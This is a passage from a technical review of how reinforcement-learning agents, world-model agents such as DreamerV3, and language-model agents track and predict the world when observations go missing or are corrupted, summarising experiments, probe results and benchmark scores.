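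The researchers also analysed 7,978 decisions about which patch of food to revisit. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less and met fewer predators. They also preferred patches they had visited more recently, which was one of the two strongest effects. An agent that predicted the cows' return should sometimes favour a patch it had visited less recently. But recently visited patches are probably also closer, and the statistical model had no term for distance, so the result doesn't rule out that the agents predicted the cows' return.

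Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured how far the memory reached by training linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions, relative to its starting point, from its current hidden state. The decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average movement for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

The researchers call the agent's behaviour "planning-like" because the agent returns directly to remembered patches and weighs several considerations when choosing among them, as people expect a planning agent to do. They also treat how far ahead they can decode its position as its planning horizon. However, they do not show that the agent compares possible sequences of actions before it acts.

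The decoders could have succeeded without any plan in the agent's memory. The agent starts at the centre of an arena 96 cells wide and often returns there. If it is 40 cells east of the centre, only eight cells from the edge, it was probably closer to the centre 50 steps ago and will probably be closer 50 steps from now. A decoder given only the agent's present position could learn this pattern and use it to estimate both past and future positions.

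When the network had no extra training in estimating its own position, decoding accuracy fell to chance, but the agent's movement patterns hardly changed. The planning-like behaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on the position information the decoders found.

Some researchers would accept weaker evidence of a world model. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) credit a video-game agent with one if a probe can predict the agent's position from its network's activity. By that standard, the ForageWorld agent with the extra training has a world model, whether or not it can predict anything about cows or predators.

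An agent that makes better decisions when given more time to compute would be better evidence of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this for another agent trained without a built-in model. The agent began to solve additional levels with extra computation in the same period of training that probes for planning-related concepts became more accurate.

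Simmons-Edler and colleagues may already have the data to test whether their agent predicts change. They logged the distance to the nearest predator and whether any predator was on screen. Researchers could train a decoder to estimate that distance just after a predator leaves the window, and compare it with a decoder that receives only the last sighting and the time since.

### Five experiments on a limited energy budget

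*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) tested whether agents' internal activity predicts events around them. "Allostatic" refers to preparing for the body's needs before they arise. The agent has 40 steps to collect three resources on a 7 by 7 grid while avoiding three threats and keeping its energy up. It senses the rough direction of the nearest resource and the nearest threat, its energy, the time, and whether it is standing on a resource.

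Hayes compared an ordinary recurrent network with several spiking networks, whose units build up charge and send a pulse when they reach a threshold. The charge that remains from one step to the next acts as memory. Hayes also gave every trained agent a trace, a hand-designed, fading record of recent observations. An episode counted as a success if the agent consumed all three resources, hit fewer than three threats, and wasted at most half of its attempts to consume.

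The first experiment tested the agents under ten observation conditions. With normal observations, the best agent succeeded in 98.1% of episodes. When the direction to the nearest resource went missing on half of the steps, the best success rate was 70.2%, and without the contact sensor it was 26.4%. In the hardest condition, which combined several problems and removed the contact sensor, no agent succeeded.

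In the second experiment, Hayes used activity from early in an episode to predict whether the agent would succeed. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, ranged from 0.715 to 0.802 across the five agents analysed, where 0.5 is chance. For the recurrent agent, a 16-number summary predicted success almost as well as the full set of measurements.

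The third experiment tested where this information came from. The trace alone predicted success best, at 0.841. Internal activity scored 0.760, barely more than the observations alone, at 0.757. Some episodes are probably easier from the start, for instance because the resources are close together, and a probe can detect that even if the agent forecasts nothing. Low energy was also easy to decode from internal activity, even after Hayes removed the variables that represented it explicitly. But the agent observes its energy at every step, so it doesn't have to remember or predict it.

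For the fourth experiment, Hayes disrupted the trained agents in 11 ways without retraining them. These seven had the largest effects:

| Change to the trained agent | Average change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the charge that spiking units carry over | −44.7 |
| Change the spiking units' "temperature" setting | −40.8 |
| Set the contact sensor to zero | −37.3 |
| Set the trace to zero | −31.3 |
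| Remove the spiking units' recurrent current | −24.6 |
| Set the trace to zero and reset the memory | −24.0 |
| Reset the memory at every step | −21.4 |

The other four, which included hiding changes in energy and switching off the energy-based controls, each cost less than 4 points.

These results show that the agents depended on their memory, but they don't show what the agents used it for. Setting the trace to zero alone reduced success more than setting it to zero and resetting the memory, although the combined change reduced reward more. If lost information were the only cause of harm, the combined change should probably have been worse on both measures. Some of the damage may therefore have come from a mismatch between the altered trace and the rest of the network. Only 13 of the 55 combinations of agent and disruption lowered both success and the accuracy of the early prediction.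 Hayes points out that a damaged agent can become easier to predict, because it may fail in the same way every time.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to prediction. Hayes used 825,000 samples to test how well internal activity predicted events in the next five steps. The AUC was 0.602 for contact with a resource, 0.648 for successful consumption, and 0.577 for hitting a threat. Internal activity was a better indicator of whether energy was currently low, with an AUC of 0.914.

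Hayes describes the information about future events as weak to moderate and does not claim that the agents have exact world models. In Hayes's view, they represent broad situations, such as approaching a resource or running short of energy, without predicting exactly what will happen next. The modest scores may partly reflect current observations, since an agent that senses a resource nearby is likely to reach it soon.

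### Enough to act on, too little to predict with

A memory can be almost perfect for choosing actions and still be useless in a long blackout. In the corridor example, each step adds 0.09 to the variance of the agent's position. Suppose the sensor is accurate, with an error variance of 0.01. A Kalman filter then settles at a gain of about 0.91, so its estimate depends almost entirely on the latest reading. The filter's error variance is 0.009, only slightly lower than the 0.01 of an agent that just copies the sensor.

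While the sensor worked, the copying agent's hidden state would have high mutual information with the belief, and the agent would act almost optimally. After ten steps without the sensor, its estimate would be off by nine cells on average. Measuring mutual information under good observations mostly tests the correction step of the belief update, while a blackout tests the prediction step.

Training on reward may also remove information that an agent needs when its observations fail. Lambrechts and colleagues' results suggest that a network tends to lose information that doesn't help it earn reward. For example, an agent that can always see where a ball is may be able to act well without remembering the ball's velocity. Once the ball is hidden, the agent would need that velocity to predict where the ball has gone.

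In theory, an agent need not keep a full belief. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out that calculating one requires a model of the environment, which model-free learning does not have, and studies agents that act on other summaries of the past. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict reward in a task where the belief consists of 25 probabilities. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, but their activity represented the belief much less well than the activity of larger networks did.

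### The experiment that would close the gap

Researchers could close this gap by training an ordinary recurrent agent on reward alone, in an environment where something important moves at varying speeds. Training would include short periods without observations, so that the agent is used to missing input. Researchers would then hide the moving object for much longer and compare the agent's hidden state with the correct open-loop prediction at every step while the object is hidden.

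Researchers should train the probe to read the object's position only while the object is visible, then keep the probe fixed during the blackout so that it can't learn to extrapolate from a stored position, velocity and elapsed time. If its reading moves with the hidden object, the network is probably updating an estimate of the object's position. Even if the reading stays still, the network may hold a forecast in another form. The researchers should then change the position estimate inside the network and check whether the agent's later actions change to match.

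No published study appears to have done all of this, but Hennig and colleagues did part of it. In one of their tasks, a reward usually arrives within 14 time steps of an odour, but in 10% of trials it never comes. A correct belief should therefore return to "waiting for the next odour" soon after step 14. When the researchers gave a trained network an odour and nothing else, its activity mostly returned to its resting state at about the right time. Networks trained without missing rewards all took longer. Probes could also decode beliefs from some untrained networks, but those networks did not show the same timing.

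This comes close to comparing a network with a belief maintained without observations. However, the absence of a reward was a real observation in this task, unlike the missing output of a broken sensor. The network also only had to track elapsed time, and its outputs did not affect what happened.

*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a robot that stays still while a target moving at 0.16 metres per second disappears from view. Two of the 128 channels in the robot's memory kept changing after the target vanished, although the visible scene did not. They might have been tracking the target, but a fading memory or an internal clock would also change. Repeating the test with targets at different speeds would help distinguish these explanations. *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* tests agents in long blackouts and, in a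 separate analysis, tests how well their internal states support prediction of future states.

Fan and Obst hid an air hockey puck for up to half a second, but did not decode its position from the defender's memory. Decoding matters because a defender can save shots during a blackout without recurrent memory. They trained one such network, which received only the last ten observations of the puck, covering about 200 milliseconds. By the end of a 400-millisecond blackout, all ten observations were blank, yet the network still saved 94.6% of the paired shots, which look identical when the blackout begins.

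This network may have started moving the arm towards the correct side while it still had some record of the puck, then used the arm's position to determine which way to continue. It saved 51.6% of the other shots, while networks with recurrent memory saved 91.6%. The recurrent networks evidently retained something useful for longer, but the save rates don't show what it was. All of these networks learned by copying a larger agent with an explicit world model, whose forecasts researchers can examine more directly.

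## Agents with a built-in world model when sensors fail

Designers build a world model into agents like the one Fan and Obst's networks copied, so researchers don't have to search for it. But the model's predictions may go wrong when the input is bad, and an agent may act on the bad input anyway.

### Prediction and correction in a learned state

Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent could predict the next frame, but it had no step for correcting a prediction. Its recurrent network learned from 10,000 drives with random actions, without access to the reward, and output a probability distribution over the next compressed frame. When that frame arrived, a separate network compressed it without using the prediction and passed the result straight to the controller. A corrupted frame would have reached the controller in the same way, however improbable it was under the prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber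 also tested open-loop prediction by replacing real frames with samples from the predictions, so that the car drove along an imagined track, but they did not use this to compensate for a failed camera.

Later agents combine prediction with correction. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues developed, keeps a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the agent's situation in a form the network learns for itself. One part, h, carries memory from step to step, and the other, z, describes the current moment. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, describe a cycle of three steps:

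remember: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

predict: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

correct: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

Here a is the action, x is the observation compressed by an encoder, and ~ means that the agent samples a value from the distribution. The agent chooses its next action from h and z. The cycle resembles a Kalman filter, except that the network q has to learn how much weight to give each frame. If every training frame was clean, q may learn to rely on frames almost completely.

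The agent can skip the correction by using the predicted state ẑ in place of the corrected state z, and repeating this gives open-loop prediction. *VIGOR* (2026) explains that DreamerV3's policy trains on imagined sequences that the model generates. These sequences were 15 steps long in Zollicoffer and colleagues' experiments. Predicted states are therefore familiar input for the policy in a short blackout, whereas blank frames might not be.

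### How one bad frame spreads

If the agent uses a corrupted frame, the resulting errors can persist after the frame has passed. *VIGOR* traces how this happens in DreamerV3. The frame alters z, which changes the current action, and z then enters the next h, which shapes later predictions. According to *StarWM* (2026), DreamerV3's built-in noise handling cannot undo these errors because it acts only after the encoder has compressed the whole image into one vector.

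A Kalman filter with a fixed gain shows how long the damage from a bad reading might last. With a gain of 0.9, a reading that is wrong by 10 cells puts the estimate wrong by 9, and one good reading reduces the error to 0.9. With a gain of 0.5, the error is 5 cells and then 2.5, so giving the sensor less weight makes the initial error smaller but slows the recovery. If the sensor fails right after the bad reading, the error remains for the whole blackout, and it grows if the reading also distorted the estimate of speed.

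Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, measured how faults spread through DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of future camera images from recent images and planned actions. They applied ten faults to a simulated drawer task and recorded how much of the change in the encoded images remained after five predicted steps. Dim light changed the encoding considerably, but only 5% of the change remained. Replacing the newest image with the one before it caused a smaller change, of which 57% remained. When they replaced an older image in the same way, only 4% remained.

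The stale newest image also affected planning. The plan that ranked first among 300 candidates with clean images fell to a median rank of 19, and to about 90 with a delay of ten steps. Yet the robot succeeded on 66% of the 50 tasks with that delay and 60% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Frequent replanning may have made up for poor early choices, though Lee and Zhang did not test this.

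These patterns depend on the model. LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns by predicting its own encoded observations, solved all 15 cube-moving tasks with clean images but only 2 in dim light.

### Dropping the most surprising sensor

Zollicoffer and colleagues try to keep bad input out of the latent state altogether. They define surprise as the difference between the corrected state and the predicted one:

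surprise = KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)] = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose z has only two values, "clear road" and "obstacle", and the model predicts a clear road with probability 0.9. A frame that raises that probability to 0.95 gives a surprise of 0.02, while one that lowers it to 0.1 gives 1.76. In the two domains where the researchers measured surprise, it rose with the intensity of the noise they added.

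When an agent has several sensors, their algorithm feeds the model one sensor at a time, with zeros for the others, and ranks the sensors by surprise. It then masks them cumulatively, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time. The agent acts on the version of the input that gave the least surprise. With seven sensors, this takes 14 evaluations and performed about as well as trying every combination, which takes 128.

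They tested the method with DreamerV3 in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three tasks: a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. The sensors included a camera, a laser scanner and several bird's-eye views. The researchers corrupted up to five sensors with random pixel noise, glare, jitter in brightness and contrast, or delayed frames, and always left at least one sensor working. They also used Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots with three camera views must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. In those tests, they replaced delayed frames with occlusion, which blocks parts of the image.

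The comparison agents were a standard DreamerV3, one trained on data with added Gaussian noise, and the Random Masked Encoder, which trains with randomly masked sensors but cannot choose which sensors to ignore after training. When sensors failed in CARLA, the standard agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The surprise-guided agent usually scored highest and its score dropped little, although delayed frames reduced every agent's performance. It also scored highest in Safety Gymnasium when views failed, with a competitive ratio of score to safety violations.

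These results show that predictions can help identify a bad sensor, but not that the agent can drive on predictions alone, because it always had a working sensor to switch to. One of the bird's-eye views contains all the semantic information the simulator can draw, so an agent left with that view has little need to predict.

Minimising surprise can also favour an uninformative sensor over an accurate one that detects a change. If an input gives the model no information, the corrected state equals the prediction and the surprise is zero.

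### One camera and a rejection threshold

An agent with only one camera can't switch sensors, so Zollicoffer and colleagues let it fall back on its predictions. The model compresses and reconstructs each frame without using its memory, and the agent calculates the average error over the N pixels:

M = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

If M is five standard deviations from its average in normal driving, the agent rejects the frame and uses the predicted state. Otherwise it uses the frame, or a cleaned version that the model reconstructs using its memory. After a series of rejections, the first accepted frame realigns the latent state with the world.

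The reconstruction leaves out the agent's memory, so M measures whether a frame resembles normal frames. It does not measure surprise as defined above, which depends on what the model expected at that moment. A frozen camera would probably pass the threshold, since an old frame still looks normal. The single-camera tests used colour fringing, Gaussian noise, glare, jitter and occlusion, but no frozen or delayed frames.

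On the four-lane road, the researchers compared this agent with a standard DreamerV3, a DreamerV3 with median-filtered frames, and HRSSM, a related model designed to suppress irrelevant detail. Their agent scored highest under all five faults. For every method, corrupting a larger share of frames did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely. Open-loop errors that build up between good frames would explain this for the agent that rejects frames. The blackouts were probably short, though. If 75% of frames were corrupted at random, a blackout would have lasted four frames on average.

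The scores for the main rule appear only in graphs, but the researchers give numbers for two alternatives. One rejects frames by the KL surprise, and the other uses an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise. With 75% of frames corrupted, the average scores were:

| Rejection rule | Gaussian noise | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |
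| Trained classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |

The classifier did better on the fault it had trained on and on occlusion, but much worse on the rest. Surprise gave a modest positive score in every case, which is useful when nobody knows what will fail. However, the scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 131 to 333 for surprise.

The researchers also tried blending each accepted frame with the frame the model expected, much like a Kalman filter with a fixed gain. Blending scored higher than a ready-made image-cleaning network in nine of ten conditions, again with large variation.

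They also applied the rejection idea to Cosmos, a large model that generates video. They corrupted 75% of a recording of a robot pouring liquid and had Cosmos continue it. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures how consistent, smooth and clear the video looks, and no agent had to act on the video.

### Masking inputs during training

Blanking a sensor can itself raise a model's surprise if the model was never trained with blank sensors. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore masked sensors at random while training the multi-sensor agents. At each time step, they randomly chose between zero and all but one of the sensors and replaced their readings with a fixed value. The method is related to observational dropout, but it always left at least one sensor unmasked, so the world model learned to handle partial input but was never trained on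 a complete loss of input.

Their ablation compared training with and without masking on six tasks, three in Safety Gymnasium and three in CARLA. The masked agents learned more slowly at first but reached similar or slightly higher scores, with less variation. The researchers conclude that masking makes the model more robust to missing sensors. But they compared scores during training, so the result mainly shows that masking does little harm to final scores. Testing both kinds of agent with the same failed sensors would show how much protection masking gives.

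Raghavan and Singh tested training with missing input more directly on their simulated wheeled robot. They kept the amount of training data fixed and changed only the lengths of the blackouts in it. Matching these lengths to those in the test did not reliably improve the robot's driving.

### When the surprising event is real

In the two-value example, a frame that lowers the probability of a clear road from 0.9 to 0.1 produces the same surprise whether the lens is dirty or a pedestrian has stepped out. An agent that rejects the frame will keep driving as if the road were clear.

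Having several sensors does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the camera and laser scanner detect the pedestrian, but a bird's-eye view that shows only the planned route does not. The two accurate sensors then give the most surprising readings, so the algorithm may mask both and rely on the route view. A safer rule would check whether the surprising readings match, because independent faults are unlikely to produce the same pedestrian.

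Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tested agents on real changes to the world of Crafter, a survival game in which their agent received six views of the same scene. In one test, harmless-looking yellow blobs attacked the agent, in another some cows attacked it, and in a third all the grass turned bright yellow. Agents that masked surprising views scored better than the standard agent. Ignoring the colour of the grass is sensible, since nothing else has changed. But the agent needs to learn that some cows attack, and a higher score doesn't show that it learned to avoid them. It may have scored higher by carrying on with its usual behaviour.

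Lasting changes are a particular problem for the single-camera rule. If the world now looks different, every frame may exceed the threshold, and the agent could rely on its predictions indefinitely. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to rejected input cautiously, for example by pulling over. That would limit the harm both when the lens is dirty and when the agent wrongly rejects an image of a pedestrian, provided it can stop safely without the camera.

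### What probes found in IRIS and DIAMOND

A world model can also fail in a blackout because its internal state lacks the information needed for a forecast. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines the internals of two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

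Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives R² for the linear probes on Breakout, where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity in Breakout | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Probes on randomly initialised models failed completely in Breakout. A linear probe on the raw pixels could not recover the ball's position, but it recovered the paddle and the score almost perfectly, so those two are weak evidence that the models learned anything.

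Most of the information about the ball came from processing the current image. Probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 from the part of IRIS that converts frames into symbols, and 0.85 from the transformer, which does the predicting. Zhang suggests that the transformer may mainly represent how things change, which probes of single frames can't fully assess. The study did not probe for velocity, which a model would need to track the ball without new frames.

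Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal activity in the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. The largest shift in the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the same shift in a ball direction. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, which is plausible, but a larger shift in almost any direction might change the predictions more. The evidence would be stronger if an edit moved the predicted ball to the position it implied and an equally large random edit did not.

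Zhang replaced individual symbols with zeros, averages or random symbols to find out which mattered most, but did not test degraded frames. Replacing symbols in the area with the score and bricks had the largest effect, though Zhang measured only the effect on the next prediction. To test the models in a blackout, an experimenter could remove the ball from several frames and check whether a probe still found its position moving along the right path.

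### How long predictions stay accurate

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested open-loop prediction more directly. They recorded simulated systems under random actions, gave each model the start of a recording and the actions, and let it predict without further observations. Because the actions were random, a model could not do well by decoding the agent's own plans, as was possible in Janny and colleagues' forecasts. They scored each model by the R² between the latent state it predicted and the one it computed when given the real observations.

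Besides DreamerV3 and LeWM, they tested TD-MPC2, an agent that plans ahead in its latent state. These are the scores for swinging up a pole on a cart, in percent:

| Agent | True state as input, 10 steps | True state as input, 30 steps | Camera images as input, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 63.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 |

Within thirty steps, only 0.6 seconds of simulated time, all three models' predictions from camera images had visibly left the true path. Part of the problem was that a single image does not show velocity. When the researchers supplied the true velocity at the start, TD-MPC2's score at ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3's did not improve.

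A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocity scored only 5.0% at 30 steps. It still earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned with the true state as input. LeWM's predictions from images were far better, but it did not solve the task. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and estimates of future reward, which can make up for poor predictions while new observations keep arriving. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts and planned with the predictions alone, reward fell sharply for the camera-based versions on this task and on a simpler pendulum. A high reward with working sensors is therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent would perform if they failed.

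Accurate one-step prediction does not reliably indicate good planning either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWM on a navigation task. Planning with the two that had the smallest one-step errors worked worse than taking random actions when the goal was further away.

Predictions last longer when a model receives joint angles and similar measurements instead of images. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows a model of a four-legged robot predicting 160 steps from a 32-step history, with an error of about 0.08 radians (5 degrees) per joint. A baseline model's predicted pose had collapsed by step 96. But this is one illustrated example, and both models were accurate up to 32 steps, the length they had trained on.

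*K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) builds the Kalman filter's two steps into a world model trained on only 15 recordings per system, with noisy measurements and some of them hidden. For a simulated running robot with 8 of its 17 measurements hidden, the model's typical prediction error over 12 seconds was 0.048, compared with 0.14 for the best of five other models. For a swimming robot, the error over 6 seconds was 0.093, compared with 0.18.

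Another way to slow the growth of errors is to avoid feeding every prediction into the next. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its model to predict the effect of a whole series of actions, and reports that errors grew more slowly over 50 steps on four tasks.

These experiments measure how far ahead a model can predict when someone supplies the actions. None of them made an agent act during the blackout. If an agent acted on its own predictions, errors in those predictions would also change its actions, which could take it into situations the model predicts even less well.

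### Growing error with shrinking uncertainty

A long blackout would be less dangerous if the agent could detect when its predictions had become unreliable. In the corridor example, the Kalman filter's variance rises with every blind step, so the first new reading has more influence. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a car that stops receiving data from another vehicle. The uncertainty of the car's prediction helps it decide whether to use that prediction, reuse old data, rely only on its own sensors or request an update.

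Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that uncertainty estimates can be misleading in the type of model DreamerV3 uses. They ran 50-step predictions on four simulated movement tasks and compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced for the same actions. They measured uncertainty by how much five additional trained predictors disagreed.

When a prediction began in an unfamiliar state, the predictors disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting towards situations from its training, where the predictors agree, whatever is happening in the real environment. The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned.

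This could undermine a filter that rejects surprising input. After a long blackout, the model might very confidently predict a familiar situation, and the filter would then treat the first accurate frame as a fault. Berger and colleagues measured disagreement between separate predictors, not the spread of DreamerV3's own predictions, so it is uncertain how often this would happen. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent clean frames after blackouts of increasing length and counting how many the filter rejects.

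## Language-model agents with missing or false observations

A language model is a network that learns to continue text. In an agent based on one, a program gives the model its task, a record of earlier observations and actions, and the newest observation, which may be text, an image or a reply from a software tool. The model then writes its next action, often after some written reasoning, and the process repeats at each step.

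A recurrent agent has to carry the past in its hidden state, but a language-model agent can usually reread it. In the corridor example, it could look up its last observed cell, count its moves since then, and write that it is probably at cell 9. This would be open-loop prediction in writing, but the agent might instead make the same prediction in its internal activity without writing it down.

Rereading its record is not enough for an agent to know the current state of something that has changed since it last looked. Suppose an agent sees that a bath holds 10 centimetres of water and that the level is rising by 2 centimetres a minute, and then works in another room for five minutes. An agent that relies on its record believes the level is still 10 centimetres, while one that predicts believes it is 20. If someone secretly halves the flow as the agent leaves, the true level is 15 centimetres,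 and an agent that gives this answer must have some way of checking the bath.

An agent also has to know how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares agents' decisions about using a tool with what people would prefer after the same amount of time. Without time signals, the agents matched people's preferences about as often as random guessing would, and giving them explicit times did not solve the problem. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) points out that many methods for shortening an agent's record still treat history as a sufficient description of the present. Its agents keep a written list of beliefs and state how certain each one is.

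### Emptied observations in a household game

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. The agents were small versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, and most had been trained further on the game with reinforcement learning. At each step they received an observation and a list of possible actions. The table gives the percentage of 134 unfamiliar games that each agent solved. GiGPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods.

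| Agent | Normal | Observations emptied | False action list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |
| 1.5B model, GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 |
| 1.5B model, GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 |
| 7B model, no further training | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

The best agent solved 74.6% of the games without observations, but this doesn't show that it had a good internal model. It could still detect objects through the action list, which offers "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is there. Chen and Chen therefore added false entries that offered the target object at every location. With these entries and no observations, the agent solved 23.9% of the games, only seven more games than a fixed script that followed the false list (18.7%).

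Solving even the normal games requires little observation. Another script visited likely places in a fixed order, checked only whether the object was there, and solved all 134 games.

Chen and Chen also made 30% of the agents' manipulations fail. The best agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, and otherwise discovered the failure when a later action turned out to be impossible. In another test, they falsely told the agent that a successful action had done nothing, and it mostly carried on as before. It was more likely following a routine than trusting a forecast over the false report, because it also carried on after true reports of failure. Actions never failed like this in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to check.

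When the task named the wrong location for the object, the same agent went there first in every game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%.

Only the agent changes anything in ALFWorld, so the game can test whether an agent keeps track of its own actions, but not whether it predicts other changes while it can't see.

### Hazards that spread out of sight

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five language models in a grid game whose world changes on its own. The agent has to collect three key fragments and open a door. It sees a 5-by-5 window in which up to 20% of the cells are wrong. Hazards can spread at every step, the agent's moves sometimes fail, and every 50 steps the game may move the agent elsewhere.

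On a 6-by-6 grid, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each won between 34% and 50% of 50 games. On a 10-by-10 grid, they won between 26% and 38%. The fifth model, Qwen3, won 1 of 150 games across three grid sizes.

The outer cells are walls, so the window always covers at least 9 of the 16 inner cells on the small grid, but at most 25 of 64 on the large one. Scores could be lower on the large grid because the agents were bad at estimating what had happened out of sight, or because longer routes exposed them to more noise and failed moves. An agent that predicts should treat the cells around a hazard it saw ten steps ago as riskier than they looked then. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka recorded success, score and actions, but not what the agents believed about those cells.

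In tests that varied one disturbance at a time, GPT-5.2 did better with moderate noise than with none. This could easily be chance, because each setting had only five games and a single game changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Newer agents also have trouble with timing, even when they can look again. *Words to World* (2026) reports on 15 timed tasks in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. An agent using Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 tasks, and agents using OpenAI's Astra and Sol did so in 8. According to *STT-Arena* (2026), a dominant cause of failure in changing environments is that agents keep following a plan after the world has changed and repeat nearly the same tool call without checking. This is mainly a failure to correct a belief, since new observations were available.

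### Comparing stated beliefs with the truth

In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the end of 2025, explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects. They saw part of a room at a time, either as an image or as a text description, and were asked to record their beliefs as a map at each step.

In one of the tests that followed, a form of open-loop prediction, the agent received a series of moves and turns and had to state what it would see after them, without making them. With text, GPT-5.2 scored 71.0% and Gemini 75.3%. With images, they scored 43.8% and 47.2%, while three people who took the test scored 100%. When a script did the exploring and the models only read its observations, their text scores rose to 89.0% and 87.5%, so poor exploration explains part of the shortfall.

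These models can evidently work out much of what they would see after moving. However, the objects did not move, so the models could answer by applying geometry to the record.

Zhang and colleagues then secretly moved or turned four objects and let the agents explore again. With text, both models identified the changes almost perfectly. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% on moved objects and 14.3% on turned ones. For 68.9% of the turned objects, GPT-5.2's new map still gave the old direction. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

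Some inertia is reasonable when a new reading is unreliable. From images, GPT-5.2 recognised the direction of newly seen objects only 33.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A Kalman filter would give such a reading little weight. The inertia could also have come from the model copying the old direction from its record. Either way, the test measures how agents revise a belief after looking, because no agent could have predicted which objects the researchers would move.

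The agents' beliefs also became less accurate when nothing had moved. In the original exploration, the position they stated for an object they had already seen was less accurate than at the previous step in 32% to 44% of checks. Access to the record evidently does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs stay accurate.

### Changes that tool replies leave out

An agent that works through software often sees only part of what its actions do. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in ServiceNow, an office system in which one change can automatically trigger others. For example, giving a user a fourth piece of equipment might lower their security clearance and cause the system to take away equipment that requires a higher clearance. The reply the agent receives shows only that the assignment succeeded.

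The agents attempted 50 tasks with rules they must not break, once with tool replies alone and once with a log of every change in the database. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tool replies only | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 14 |

The agents did not fill in the missing information by predicting it. When Gupta and colleagues asked models directly which database entries an action would change, accuracy was below 30%, a failure they call "dynamics blindness".

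But the researchers never showed the agents the hidden rules. To carry out the prediction step of a belief update, an agent needs to know how each action changes the world, and nobody could guess all the consequences in a system with 55 workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. The low scores show that the models didn't already know this system, but not whether they could predict its behaviour after learning the rules. The agents also failed most tasks when they had the log, so missing observations were only part of the problem.

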